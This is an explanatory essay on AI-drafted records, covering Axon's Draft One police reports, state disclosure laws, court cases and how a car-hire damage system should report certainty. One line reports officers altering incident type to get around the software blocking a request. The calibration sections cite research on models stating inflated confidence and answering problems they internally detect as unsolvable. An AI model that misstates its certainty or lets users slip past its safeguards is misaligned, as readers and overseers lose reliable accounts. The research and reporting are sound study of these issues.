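Obvious errors are a fairly easy test, though. A deputy can spot an out-of-place frog by skimming the report and still miss that a "might" was dropped. A hire company could instead plant small errors, such as the wrong door or a missing hedge, in a random sample of drafts and count how many its clerks catch. It would need to remove any planted errors they missed automatically before a report went out, or the test would put false statements into the record.

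Sever expects supervisors and the records department to catch whatever officers miss. These reviewers can catch a report that is incomplete or makes no sense, but they were not at the scene, so they cannot tell when a report attributes a "no" to the wrong person unless they open the recording.

### Records written by people

People also write inaccurate records, so a fair comparison has to count their errors too. *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner and colleagues, 2020) compared doctors' notes with hidden recordings of 105 visits by actors posing as patients. The notes contained 636 errors, of which 455 were omissions and 181 were records of things that hadn't happened. Nine notes in ten had at least one error. Omissions were also the larger group in the AI-written notes, but the two studies counted errors too differently to compare their rates.

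The Chicago opinion contains more blatant examples. One agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the footage showed them just standing there when agents first used force. Agents also reported that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, but the video showed agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside. Nothing in the opinion shows that a model wrote either report, and people also write self-serving accounts without software.

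AI drafts may be better in some respects. Josh Weishar, a Heber City sergeant, thought they usually included more detail than he would have written himself, since an officer typing from memory keeps only the key facts. More detail means more claims that could be wrong, but it also gives the other party more to check if she can get the recording.

One disadvantage of the model is that a fault in it or its instructions can affect every branch on the same day, while a clerk's bad habits affect only the reports she writes. A clerk who invents a detail can also at least try to explain where it came from. The hire company can compare the two by running the same claim-by-claim check on 50 reports from its clerks and 50 from the system, with the names removed, and counting how many claims fail in each set and how many of those failures favour the company.

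## Keeping the source, the drafts and the edits

The hire company can compare its clerks' reports with its system's only if it knows which words were the clerk's and which were the system's. The finished report on the scratch doesn't show this, so the company has to save the source, the drafts and the edits on the day the report is written.

### What to keep

| Item | What nobody can find out without it |
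|---|---|
| Source material | Whether the sentences in the report match the photographs, recordings and forms |
| Model name and version | Whether test results and known faults apply to this report |
| Instructions and settings | Whether the model chose to make a finding or the company told it to |
| First output | What the model wrote before anyone changed it |
| Each edit, with its author and time | Who changed a finding, and whether they did so before or after the renter complained |
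| Sign-off | Who vouches for the report, and what they checked |

Losing the source material does the most damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of a bill on police reports, describes a healthcare case in which an AI system recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. Anyone with a recording of the conversation could quickly correct the error, but without one the patient would have to disprove a plausible sentence in a medical record.

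The company should also note which files the model received. The company may have stored eight sharp pickup photographs, but they don't support the report if the model never opened them.

The model version matters because suppliers update their models, sometimes without renaming the product. Suppose a supplier discovers in June that the version it shipped in March recorded raindrops as scratches. A rental company that didn't record versions can't tell which renters to refund.

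A finding that looks like the model's own judgment can come from its instructions, as when a template requires a sentence on when the damage happened. The renter may need a court order to see the instructions, but an order won't help if the company never saved them.

The company should save the first output because it can't recreate it later by running the model again. The wording varies from run to run, and the supplier may have retired that version. The company should also record how many drafts the system generated, because a clerk who generates five and keeps the harshest has influenced the report without editing it.

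Comparing the first output with the final report shows what changed, but not who changed it or when. A clerk who deletes a "might" at the desk may have just looked at the door, while a manager who deletes it a week after the renter complains is probably thinking about the dispute.

### A provenance file for the scratch

In the invented example, the provenance file could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
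|---|---|
| Rental | No. 4471; pickup May 3, 09:12; return May 6, 14:10 |
| Given to the model | 8 pickup photographs, 8 return images, scanner output, price list |
| Kept but not given to the model | Recording of attendant and renter, 14:12 to 14:15 |
| Scanner | Software version 3.2; smallest mark reported, 20 mm; billing threshold, 5% |
| Language model | Version 2.1; randomness setting, 0.7 |
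| Instructions | Damage template 7, full text attached |
| Drafts generated | One, at 14:29 |
| First output | "40 mm scratch on left rear door. No scratch visible in pickup photographs. Damage may have occurred during rental. Repair cost: $400." |
| Edits | 14:31, clerk 18 deleted "may have"; reason left blank |
| Sign-off | 14:32, clerk 18; opened the return images but not the pickup photographs |
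| Sent to renter | 14:33 |

The one-page file shows that the model's draft contained a hedge and that a clerk removed it without opening the photographs that might have justified the hedge. She may have had a good reason, but the company now has to give one. If the file instead showed that she had spent ten minutes comparing photographs before she signed, the same four sentences would deserve more weight as evidence.

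A clerk can open a photograph without looking at it, so a log of opened files doesn't prove that anyone examined them. The company could also rewrite the file later without detection, unless it uses hashes (short codes that change when a file changes) and trusted timestamps.

### Draft One and its missing drafts

Draft One, the Axon product that wrote the frog report, is the best-documented example of a system that discards its drafts. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals.

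Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that he has reviewed it, and pastes it into the department's records system. At the time of the investigation, Draft One saved neither the original draft nor any later version, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, so only he could say, from memory, which words were his.

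At a roundtable on the product, an Axon product manager told customers that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and attorneys' offices. Prosecutors have to disclose certain evidence to the defence, but they can't disclose a draft that no longer exists.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives a more sympathetic reason. Drafts stay in the browser tab so that copies of police reports don't end up outside the department's records system. Stray copies are a risk because reports can name victims and witnesses. But the department could avoid this by storing the draft in its own system, next to the report.

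Another Axon employee's defence was that nobody expects an officer who types a report in a word processor to save every draft. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report combines the work of two parties, Axon and the officer. EFF's argument is stronger. An officer's typed drafts are all versions of his own account, but with Draft One he starts from a model's account, and the final report presents it as his.

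Axon also promoted its audit log as the main transparency measure, according to EFF. The log showed when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings. The log helps establish that somebody used the software, but it contains nothing about the text.

Departments also struggled to identify which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure sentence that it could search for. When police in Frederick, Colorado, had trouble answering a records request, Axon told them that it tracked these reports internally and exported the data. A project document from Axon (2025) describes comparing the generated reports with the final ones, so it was technically possible to study officers' edits.

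EFF wants police to stop using AI to write reports, and its view of Axon's motives reflects that position. But Axon's own staff and manuals confirm EFF's central finding that the software discarded the drafts.

### What Axon has changed since

Departments can now keep the original drafts. Axon announced this option for December 2025, to support new laws that require departments to keep them, and offers it only to US police. It is off by default. When a department turns it on, Axon saves the model's first draft but none of the officer's edited versions.

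Officers can now also type or dictate notes before the model writes, and Draft One works these into the narrative. Axon doesn't save the notes, although the audit trail shows that the officer provided some. Suppose the first draft of a drunk-driving report mentions a smell of alcohol, but nobody on the recording mentions one. The officer may have included it in the notes, or the model may have invented it. The saved draft doesn't show which, so the department would need to keep the notes too.

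The logs have improved more. Axon's guide describes a report that lists all use of Draft One across a department, which would have helped Frederick's police. The audit trail also includes the incident type and charge level that the officer entered, so supervisors can see whether an officer changed the incident type to get around the software blocking a request.

The signature requirement is weaker than it looks because one version of the software lets an officer copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before signing anything.

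### California's SB 524 and Utah's law

California's legislature passed SB 524 in 2025, with the state's public defenders as sponsors and groups representing police chiefs and officers opposed. The law is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code and has been in force since January 2026. When the governor signed it, EFF pointed out that departments would need Axon to change Draft One, save the drafts themselves or drop the product. Utah had acted earlier, with Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but its law asks for much less:

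| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report names each AI program and carries a fixed statement that AI wrote all or part of it | Report states that it contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | Officer verifies having reviewed the report and that the facts are true | Author certifies having reviewed it for accuracy |
| First draft | Agency keeps it as long as the final report | No requirement |
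| Audit trail | Shows who used the AI and which footage it used | No requirement |
| Status of drafts | Not an officer's statement | No rule |
| What the law covers | Narratives that AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Any law enforcement record that someone makes with generative AI |

Utah's law covers more records than California's. An officer who gave ChatGPT a typed sentence and some photographs, much as the federal agent near Chicago did, would clearly have to disclose using it in Utah, while in California he could argue that the law's definition doesn't cover what he did. But a defendant in Utah who doubts a sentence in the report may have no draft to compare it with.

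California's rule that a draft is not an officer's statement protects officers from words they never adopted. Defence lawyers often attack a witness's testimony by showing that he once gave a different account. If a model writes in a draft that the suspect shouted, and the officer deletes that because it didn't happen, treating the draft as his earlier account would be unfair. The draft could still be useful to the defence, because a lawyer could ask the officer why he deleted a sentence that helped her client.

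The same reasoning applies to the hire company. "May have occurred" was not the company's statement until somebody approved it. But the clerk personally deleted "may have", and the company is responsible for that edit.

An earlier version of the bill would have made agencies keep every draft, according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. The final version requires them to keep only the first. Comparing that draft with the signed report shows the overall difference between what the model wrote and what the officer signed, but not whether the officer or his supervisor made a particular change. The law also doesn't mention the model's version, instructions or settings. *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office, quotes the head of the public defenders' association as saying that everyone in the legal system deserves to know "who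 wrote the police report".

A department could also turn on Axon's new option and still break the law. One setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on, which may happen before the department deletes the report. Axon's guide warns departments not to use this setting if they have to keep reports longer than recordings.

Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have gone further by requiring agencies to publish which safeguards their software offers, such as planted errors or a minimum amount of editing, and whether officers can switch them off. The state's senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a page tracking the bill, shows no House vote in favour before the bill returned to the senate, which filed it away in March.

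### The Arizona drunk-driving case

On October 29, 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a driver on a Phoenix motorway for allegedly driving drunk at 100 miles per hour. The trooper's report mentioned the smell of alcohol on the driver's breath, open containers in the car and "six out of six" signs of intoxication in sobriety tests. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the report ended with a note that Truleo AI, a competitor of Draft One, had helped generate it and that the content reflected the trooper's own observations. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, quotes another line stating that the facts came solely from the trooper's account.

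The court could hold the driver only if it found probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that he had committed a crime. Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations, so he could not determine probable cause and released the driver. The prosecution can still go ahead.

Fenzel didn't find that anything in the report was false, but he couldn't tell where details such as the smell of alcohol came from. A microphone can't record a smell, so the trooper may have mentioned it aloud or typed it in, or the model may have added it as a stock detail. According to the note at the end, it came from the trooper, but the note contained nothing the court could use to check this.

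One can reasonably disagree with the decision. Lawyers often draft statements for witnesses, and courts accept them because the witness vouches for the contents. A representative of the trooper's department said its policy makes the trooper the author, responsible for checking the draft against body-camera footage. A supervisor must then review it. If both did this carefully, the report may have been as reliable as any other. But people readily sign faulty drafts, so a court shouldn't assume the checks were careful, and the report included no evidence of them.

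A second case followed within weeks. Police in Gilbert, near Phoenix, arrested a woman on November 12 after a domestic dispute and used Draft One for the report. Fenzel rejected the most serious charge because, according to the narrative, she had made no specific threats and had not moved toward the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but noted that the evidence had limited weight because he had so little information about how much the AI had contributed. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) groups the two decisions together, but the use of AI prevented a finding of probable cause only in the drunk-driving case.

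#### The prosecutor's template

On November 10, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes serious crime in the Phoenix area, emailed police agencies about these disclosures. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) describes the email, which Grigg's television station obtained. The office admitted it didn't yet know what judges expected, but offered a template in which officers would state that they had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from their own investigation.

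This statement is helpful when an officer wrote the report and had a model tidy it. It would probably be untrue if the officer used Draft One, which composes the narrative itself from a transcript and any notes or form entries the officer supplied. A template also loses its value once every officer pastes it into every report, since the court learns nothing about the report in front of it.

#### When a disclosure informs the reader

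A reader who sees only a disclosure knows that something might be wrong, but not where. The sentence California requires is the same whether a model wrote the entire report or one paragraph. A cautious reader may therefore distrust the whole report, including the parts a person wrote from memory, and a busy reader will learn to skip the sentence.

It can also put officers who disclose their use of AI at a disadvantage. If the Arizona trooper had used AI and left out the note, the court would have had no reason to hesitate. Making disclosure compulsory reduces this problem, but an officer who expects the court to discount his report still has a motive to hide his use of AI. Some prosecutors have avoided the question. In a memo quoted by EFF, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused for now to accept any police narrative written with AI's help.

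Still, if the drafts exist, even a bare disclosure is better than none, because the other party then knows to ask for them. It also makes the reports searchable, as it did in Palm Beach County.

The hire company could write a much more useful disclosure that lets the renter see which sentence to question: "A language model wrote this report from the return scan and eight pickup photographs. A clerk changed 'may have occurred' to 'occurred'. The first draft and the photographs are available on request."

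### What insurers have to keep

Insurers have faced detailed record-keeping rules for decades. California's Fair Claims Settlement Practices Regulations require a claim file to contain all documents, notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to the claim. The file must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the relevant events and their dates, and to determine what the insurer did. Insurers must keep files for the current year and the previous four. New York has a similar rule on reconstructing events, and generally requires insurers to keep a file for at least six years after they close it.

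California's standard suits model-written records well because it is based on what a later reader needs to work out. It doesn't mention AI, so insurers have to decide how it applies. Suppose the caller who noticed water under her fridge on Monday had cover that started the day before. An adjuster reads a model's summary of her file, concludes that the leak began before her cover started, and refuses the claim. If the software generates a new summary each time someone opens the file and saves none of them, an examiner would find the call recording and the refusal, but not the summary that led to the refusal. The insurer should therefore save the version the adjuster read.

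It is less clear whether "work papers" also include a draft that nobody used. An insurer could argue that a discarded draft had no effect on the claim. That argument is convincing if the draft was garbled, but much less so if the adjuster discarded a $9,000 estimate and generated another for $6,000.

These rules mainly serve regulators, who can examine the files. They don't automatically give a policyholder the right to see her own file, though she may get access through a complaint or a lawsuit. Hire companies generally have no equivalent duty to keep damage files, so a renter depends largely on what the company chose to save.

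### The case against keeping everything

Cost is the weakest objection to keeping the source, drafts and edits. If each rental produces 16 photographs of 3 megabytes each, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping one rental's photographs for five years costs about 6 cents. Keeping an hour of video at 2 gigabytes for the same period would cost $2.40, which adds up for a police force. But the drafts, instructions and edits are text, so storing them costs almost nothing.

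Privacy is a more serious concern. Recordings pick up bystanders, and photographs show number plates and belongings. Drafts can be worse, because they may contain false accusations that a reviewer correctly removed. If the first draft about the scratch had contained a made-up admission by the renter, she might not want the company to keep it for six years. EU data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, although they may keep what they need for legal claims. Axon's software deletes a draft when a department expunges the report it belongs to, which seems right.

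Companies probably worry most about the risk of litigation. A saved draft gives the other side something to quote, and an innocent edit can look suspicious. A clerk who changes "dent" to "scratch" because the model got it wrong might have to explain the change a year later. If clerks expect trouble over every change, they might stop correcting drafts or correct them in another program.

Deleting drafts also carries a risk. In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant material once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it loses irreplaceable electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. A jury may assume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to keep it from the other side. A system that deletes drafts within minutes may do so before the duty begins, but a company that chose the system to avoid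 the trouble of disclosing drafts would find it hard to explain its intentions. Small claims courts seldom go into such detail, but a judge there can still give the report less weight if its drafts were deleted.

A sensible compromise is to keep different records for different lengths of time. When the hire company bills a renter, it should keep the whole provenance file and its source material until the time limit for a lawsuit has passed (six years for most contract claims in England). When a car comes back undamaged, the company can delete any recording of the renter within weeks, but it should keep the photographs somewhat longer because they may show that a later renter didn't cause a scratch.

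## Stating how certain each finding is

The provenance file shows that a clerk deleted "may have" from the sentence about when the scratch happened. Restoring the words would make the sentence more accurate but not much more useful, because "may have occurred during rental" could mean a 6% chance or a 90% chance, and the renter would probably respond to those very differently.

A general warning about AI helps even less. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the notice that ChatGPT's users see: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice is true, but it applies equally to the scratch's length and its date, so the renter can't tell from it which one to check.

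### What to state about each finding

A reader first needs to know whether a person or device observed the fact, somebody reported it, or the system inferred it. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for criminal cases in England and Wales, treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but not necessarily "None of the material was present". Similarly, "the door was undamaged at pickup" would be an inference from the observation "no scratch visible in pickup photographs".

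Measurements need a margin of error. Suppose tests show that the scanner's lengths are nearly always within 6 mm of the true length, so the scratch it measured at 40 mm is almost certainly between 34 and 46 mm long. The margin matters only if the price changes somewhere in that range. If the company charged $250 for scratches up to 35 mm and $400 for longer ones, the scan would not establish that the higher price applies. Under the guidance, an analyst likewise can't say that a sample exceeds a legal limit unless the whole range lies above it.

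For each inference, the report should give the method's error rate in similar conditions, because a scanner that works well on clean, dry cars may do badly on wet, dirty ones. The report should also state what the system could not observe.

| Finding | Basis | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mm mark on left rear door | Scanner observed it | Length within 6 mm; door dirty |
| No scratch in pickup photographs | Model observed it in one photograph | Glare covers the lower half of the door |
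| Renter had not noticed the mark | Renter reported it | Time in the recording |
| Damage occurred during rental | System inferred it | How often such findings are right on dirty cars |
| Repair cost of $400 | Price list | Nobody has assessed what repair the door needs |

### How often a flag is right

Sales brochures rarely include the figure that matters here, which is how often a flagged car really has new damage. Calculating it requires the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of cases with nothing to find that it flags anyway.

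Suppose that 3% of 10,000 returned cars have new damage, and that the hire company's system flags 95% of those cars as newly damaged (its sensitivity) and 2% of the others (its false positive rate). A false positive could be dirt, a reflection, or an old scratch that the pickup photographs missed.

| | Cars | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New damage | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| No new damage | 9,700 | 194 | 9,506 |
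| Total | 10,000 | 479 | 9,521 |

Of the 479 flags, 285 are right, or about 59%, which is lower than the 95% figure alone might suggest. Undamaged cars outnumber damaged ones by 32 to 1, so even a 2% error rate among them produces many false flags. A clear scan is much more reliable, since only 15 of the 9,521 unflagged cars have new damage.

The 3% is the base rate, or how common new damage is before anyone looks at the scan. It is easy to get wrong because company figures, such as Hertz's 97% of scans without billable damage, show how many cars the process found damaged, not how many actually were. If the system in the example flagged 3% of cars, only about 1.1% of all cars would have new damage, and about a third of the flags would be right.

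#### The same result with a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a finding is if one account is true than if the rival account is true. The system flags 95% of cars with new damage and 2% of cars without it, so the ratio for a flag is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5.

To use the ratio, one multiplies it by the odds before the scan:

300/9,700 × 47.5 ≈ 1.47

Odds of 1.47 to 1 equal a probability of about 59%. This method is useful because it separates the strength of the scan from the base rate. With the same ratio of 47.5, a flag would be right 32% of the time if 1% of cars had new damage, and 84% of the time if 10% did.

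The ratio also changes with conditions. The left rear door was dirty at return. If the false positive rate on dirty cars is 10% instead of 2%, the ratio falls to 9.5, and a flag on such a car is right only about 23% of the time. A renter who saw only an average error rate for all cars would not know this.

### Adding an inspector

Suppose the company sends an inspector to every flagged car. She detects 90% of new damage and wrongly reports it on 10% of cars that have none, so her likelihood ratio is 9. If her mistakes are independent of the system's, she confirms about 256 of the 285 correct flags and 19 of the 194 false ones, so about 93% of the flags she confirms are correct. When she finds no new damage on a flagged car, the chance that there is some falls to 14%.

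She is a worse detector than the scanner, but she adds a lot because she makes different mistakes. A second model that examines the same photograph adds much less. If the first model mistakes a reflection for a scratch, the second probably will too, even if another company built it. Suppose the second model confirms 90% of the correct flags and 80% of the false ones. Its confirmation then raises the probability that a flag is correct only from 59% to 62%.

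Even the inspector may be less independent than she seems. If she sees the car only at return, she can rule out dirt and reflections, but she will confirm an old scratch as readily as a new one. She needs good evidence of the door's condition at pickup to reach the 93%. She should also examine the car before she sees where the software marked it. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly says that peer review is more valuable when the reviewer doesn't know the first expert's opinion. The guidance also warns that treating related findings as independent can count the same evidence twice.

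### Is 59% enough to win?

Both 59% and 93% exceed the civil standard of more likely than not and the hire company's 5% threshold for sending a bill. But if 59% were enough by itself, the company could win against all 479 flagged renters, including the 194 whose cars had no new damage. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a statistic alone should satisfy the civil standard.

A more practical problem is deciding which base rate to use. The 3% figure covers every renter, including people who hire vans for a month, but this renter had the car for three days. If only 1% of three-day rentals end with new damage, the probability of new damage given the flag is 32%, and the company doesn't meet the standard of proof. The company could reply that airport rentals have more damage than average, and the renter could reply that careful drivers cause less. Each side can choose a group that favors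 its case, and there may be no good data on either group.

The choice of group matters less when the evidence is stronger. If the inspector independently agrees with the flag, even a 1% base rate gives an 81% probability of new damage. Evidence about this particular rental, such as where the renter parked or a photograph she took at pickup, can also help more than a long debate about which group to use. All of these figures concern only whether there is new damage, not whether it costs $400 to repair.

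### Calibration

Some systems attach a confidence to each finding, such as "90% likely to be new". A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its "90%" findings are correct.

To test this, the company needs past findings for which it can establish the truth independently, for example by having people wash and inspect the cars at both pickup and return. It then groups the findings by stated confidence and counts how many were right. In an invented test of 400 findings, the results might be:

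| Stated confidence | Findings | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 20 points |
| 75% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 3 points |

Researchers often average the gaps, weighted by the number of findings in each group, and call the result the expected calibration error. Here it is about 13 points. The company can also use the table to correct its reports by printing 75% in place of the system's 95%. This requires enough findings in each group, because with only 20, a true rate of 75% could easily appear as 60% or 90%.

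A system can be well calibrated and still not help separate good flags from bad ones. This would happen if 59% of its flags were correct and it gave 59% for every flagged car. The Brier score is a better measure of this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all the findings. A correct finding at 90% scores 0.01 and an incorrect one scores 0.81, so lower is better. A system gets its best expected score by stating the probability its evidence supports.

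### Can language models judge their own certainty?

The company can't just ask the language model how sure it is, because the answer is generated text, like the rest of the report. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how reliable those people turn out to be.

A model's stated confidence is still informative, but it is often too high. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models had to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they put the chance at 34%, but it was about 10%. A model that writes damage reports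 could similarly be too cautious about whether there is a mark and too sure about when it appeared.

Models vary widely in how well they judge their own certainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers they could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one human volunteer. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

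Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models overstated their accuracy on a hard test by 60 to 78 points. Stronger models have since come out, but a hire company that writes thousands of reports may well choose a small, cheap one.

#### Confidence about photographs

Models that read images can also state a confidence that barely depends on their own description of the image, and calibration scores can miss this. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, changed a model's description of an image and checked whether its stated confidence changed. It barely moved in about 40% of comparisons, and in 82% to 90% for a version with extra calibration training. The model's confidence was higher when the researchers hid all of its reasoning from it than when they hid only part.

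The models also often expressed doubt, with phrases such as "let me recheck", but their confidence did not consistently fall afterwards. One model corrected itself repeatedly, got the wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10. These were small models working mainly on mathematical problems, so the exact figures may not apply to car doors. But the results show how a model could be well calibrated over a thousand doors while its confidence about a particular door depended little on the photograph.

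A model's stated confidence is probably less reliable when the photograph is poor. Earlier research summarised in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that calibration deteriorated as images became more corrupted, while the models remained overconfident. A review of 1,000 samples in *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that confident wrong answers came mostly from models misperceiving images or seeing things that weren't there. Glare and dirt are therefore reasons to distrust the model's stated confidence as well as its finding.

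#### What training does

Companies first train language models to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers people like. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after the later training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but calibration error rose by 13.1.

They also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared to come from a user. The average difference was between 16 and 27 points, depending on how they asked. The hire company could therefore show the model the finished finding as if someone else had written it, and ask how likely it is to be right. This reduces overconfidence, but the company still has to test the figures.

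Models may contain better information about their accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it examined, but this signal was almost unrelated to the models' stated confidence. Using the signal to adjust the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A hire company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read this signal, so the supplier would have to make the adjustment.

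Training can also reward calibration directly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, often gives credit only for being right, so the model isn't penalized for guessing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a reward for accurate confidence, which improved calibration substantially with little loss of accuracy.

#### When a model should decline to answer

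Sometimes the right finding is that the photographs don't show when the damage happened. Models have had little reason to learn to say so. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so guessing can only improve the score. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length did poorly on questions with no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that such models often detected internally that a problem was unsolvable but answered it anyway.

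*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a value in between for declining. If declining earns 0.8, answering earns more on average only when the model has more than an 80% chance of being right. Ordinary training with these rewards could produce a model that always declined, so the researchers changed the training objective so that the model still had some incentive to solve problems. On a competition mathematics test, wrong answers fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 points.

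Leading models now differ greatly in this respect. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only about 4% of the questions they did not get right, and declined or partially answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of all questions, or more than half of those it did not get right.

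A hire company's template can undo this progress. If every report must include when the damage happened, the model has to give a time even if the photographs don't show one. The template should allow "the photographs do not show whether the scratch was there at pickup" as a complete answer.

### How forensic scientists report the strength of evidence

For decades, forensic scientists have worked on the similar problem of telling a court how much weight a finding deserves without deciding the case. In 2015, the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* presented a shared approach for nearly sixty European laboratories, based on rival hypotheses and likelihood ratios. The English guidance of 2026 follows the same logic. That guidance covers criminal cases, so it doesn't bind a hire company, but much of it would work well in a damage report.

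The expert has to compare two accounts, usually one from each side. Here, the company says the scratch happened during the rental, and the renter says it was already there but glare hid it in the pickup photograph. Suppose tests show that glare this bad hides an existing scratch of this size 70% of the time. The photograph is then certain to show no scratch if the scratch is new, and has a 70% chance of showing none if it is old. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

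On the guidance's verbal scale, a ratio below about 3 does not help decide between the accounts. A clear photograph that would miss an old scratch only 5% of the time would give a ratio of 20, and the expert would call the observation "more probable" on the company's account. A scanner flag's ratio of 47.5 falls in the same band, 10 to 100. But multiplying it by the ratio for the pickup photograph would count that photograph twice, because the system already used it to flag the car.

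How precisely an expert should state the ratio depends on the data. When there is a large, relevant set of test results, the guidance calls for a figure, with 47.5 rounded to 48. With limited data, the expert gives only the order of magnitude and the matching words. With no data beyond experience, the expert uses words and discloses that other experts may differ. A hire company that has never tested its scanner on dirty cars therefore should not report a figure such as 48.

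The guidance also warns against "consistent with" when the expert has heard only one side's account. A scratch may be consistent with a scrape in the renter's car park, but also with one the week before. Experts should make clear that a likelihood ratio is not the probability that an account is true, because that probability also depends on the other evidence.

#### What critics say

Critics say a likelihood ratio can make a guess look scientific. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, support the approach but cite objections to untested ratios that experts assign by judgment. In one study they describe, handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were, and their estimates were off by an average of 20 percentage points.

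Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US standards agency NIST, argued that a likelihood ratio reflects the expert's assumptions, and that a judge or juror shouldn't simply adopt it. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) published a rebuttal, *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence: A closer look"*. Given Lund and Iyer's argument, the hire company should disclose the test results and assumptions along with the ratio, so that the renter can dispute them.

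A ratio can also leave out mundane mistakes. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020), in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio...*, note that a likelihood ratio doesn't communicate the possibility that a sample was contaminated or mislabelled. For the scratch, the equivalent mistake is filing the photographs under the wrong booking. A test that uses only correctly filed photographs will not detect this, so the company should test the whole process, including filing.

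### How readers treat numbers and hedges

The most serious practical problem with likelihood ratios is that readers misunderstand them. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on studies that presented ratios to laypeople. Participants usually gave the evidence far too little weight. After being told that a finding was a million times more probable on one account than on the other, they often changed their odds by a factor of less than ten.

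Explaining what a likelihood ratio means barely helped people use it. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, by Thompson, Grady and Morrison, reports an experiment in which participants watched videoed testimony. Only 7 of the 232 participants given an explanation clearly updated their beliefs correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 given none.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake, which hurts the renter instead of the company, by treating the ratio as the odds that the account is true. A judge who did this with the example's ratio of 47.5 would conclude that the renter's car had a 98% chance of new damage, when the right figure is 59%.

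Describing the strength of evidence in words can also mislead readers. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes an experiment in which mock jurors saw slightly incriminating evidence. They thought the defendant a little more likely to be guilty when the evidence was expressed as a ratio of 4.5, but less likely than before when it was described as "weak or limited", although it still pointed towards guilt.

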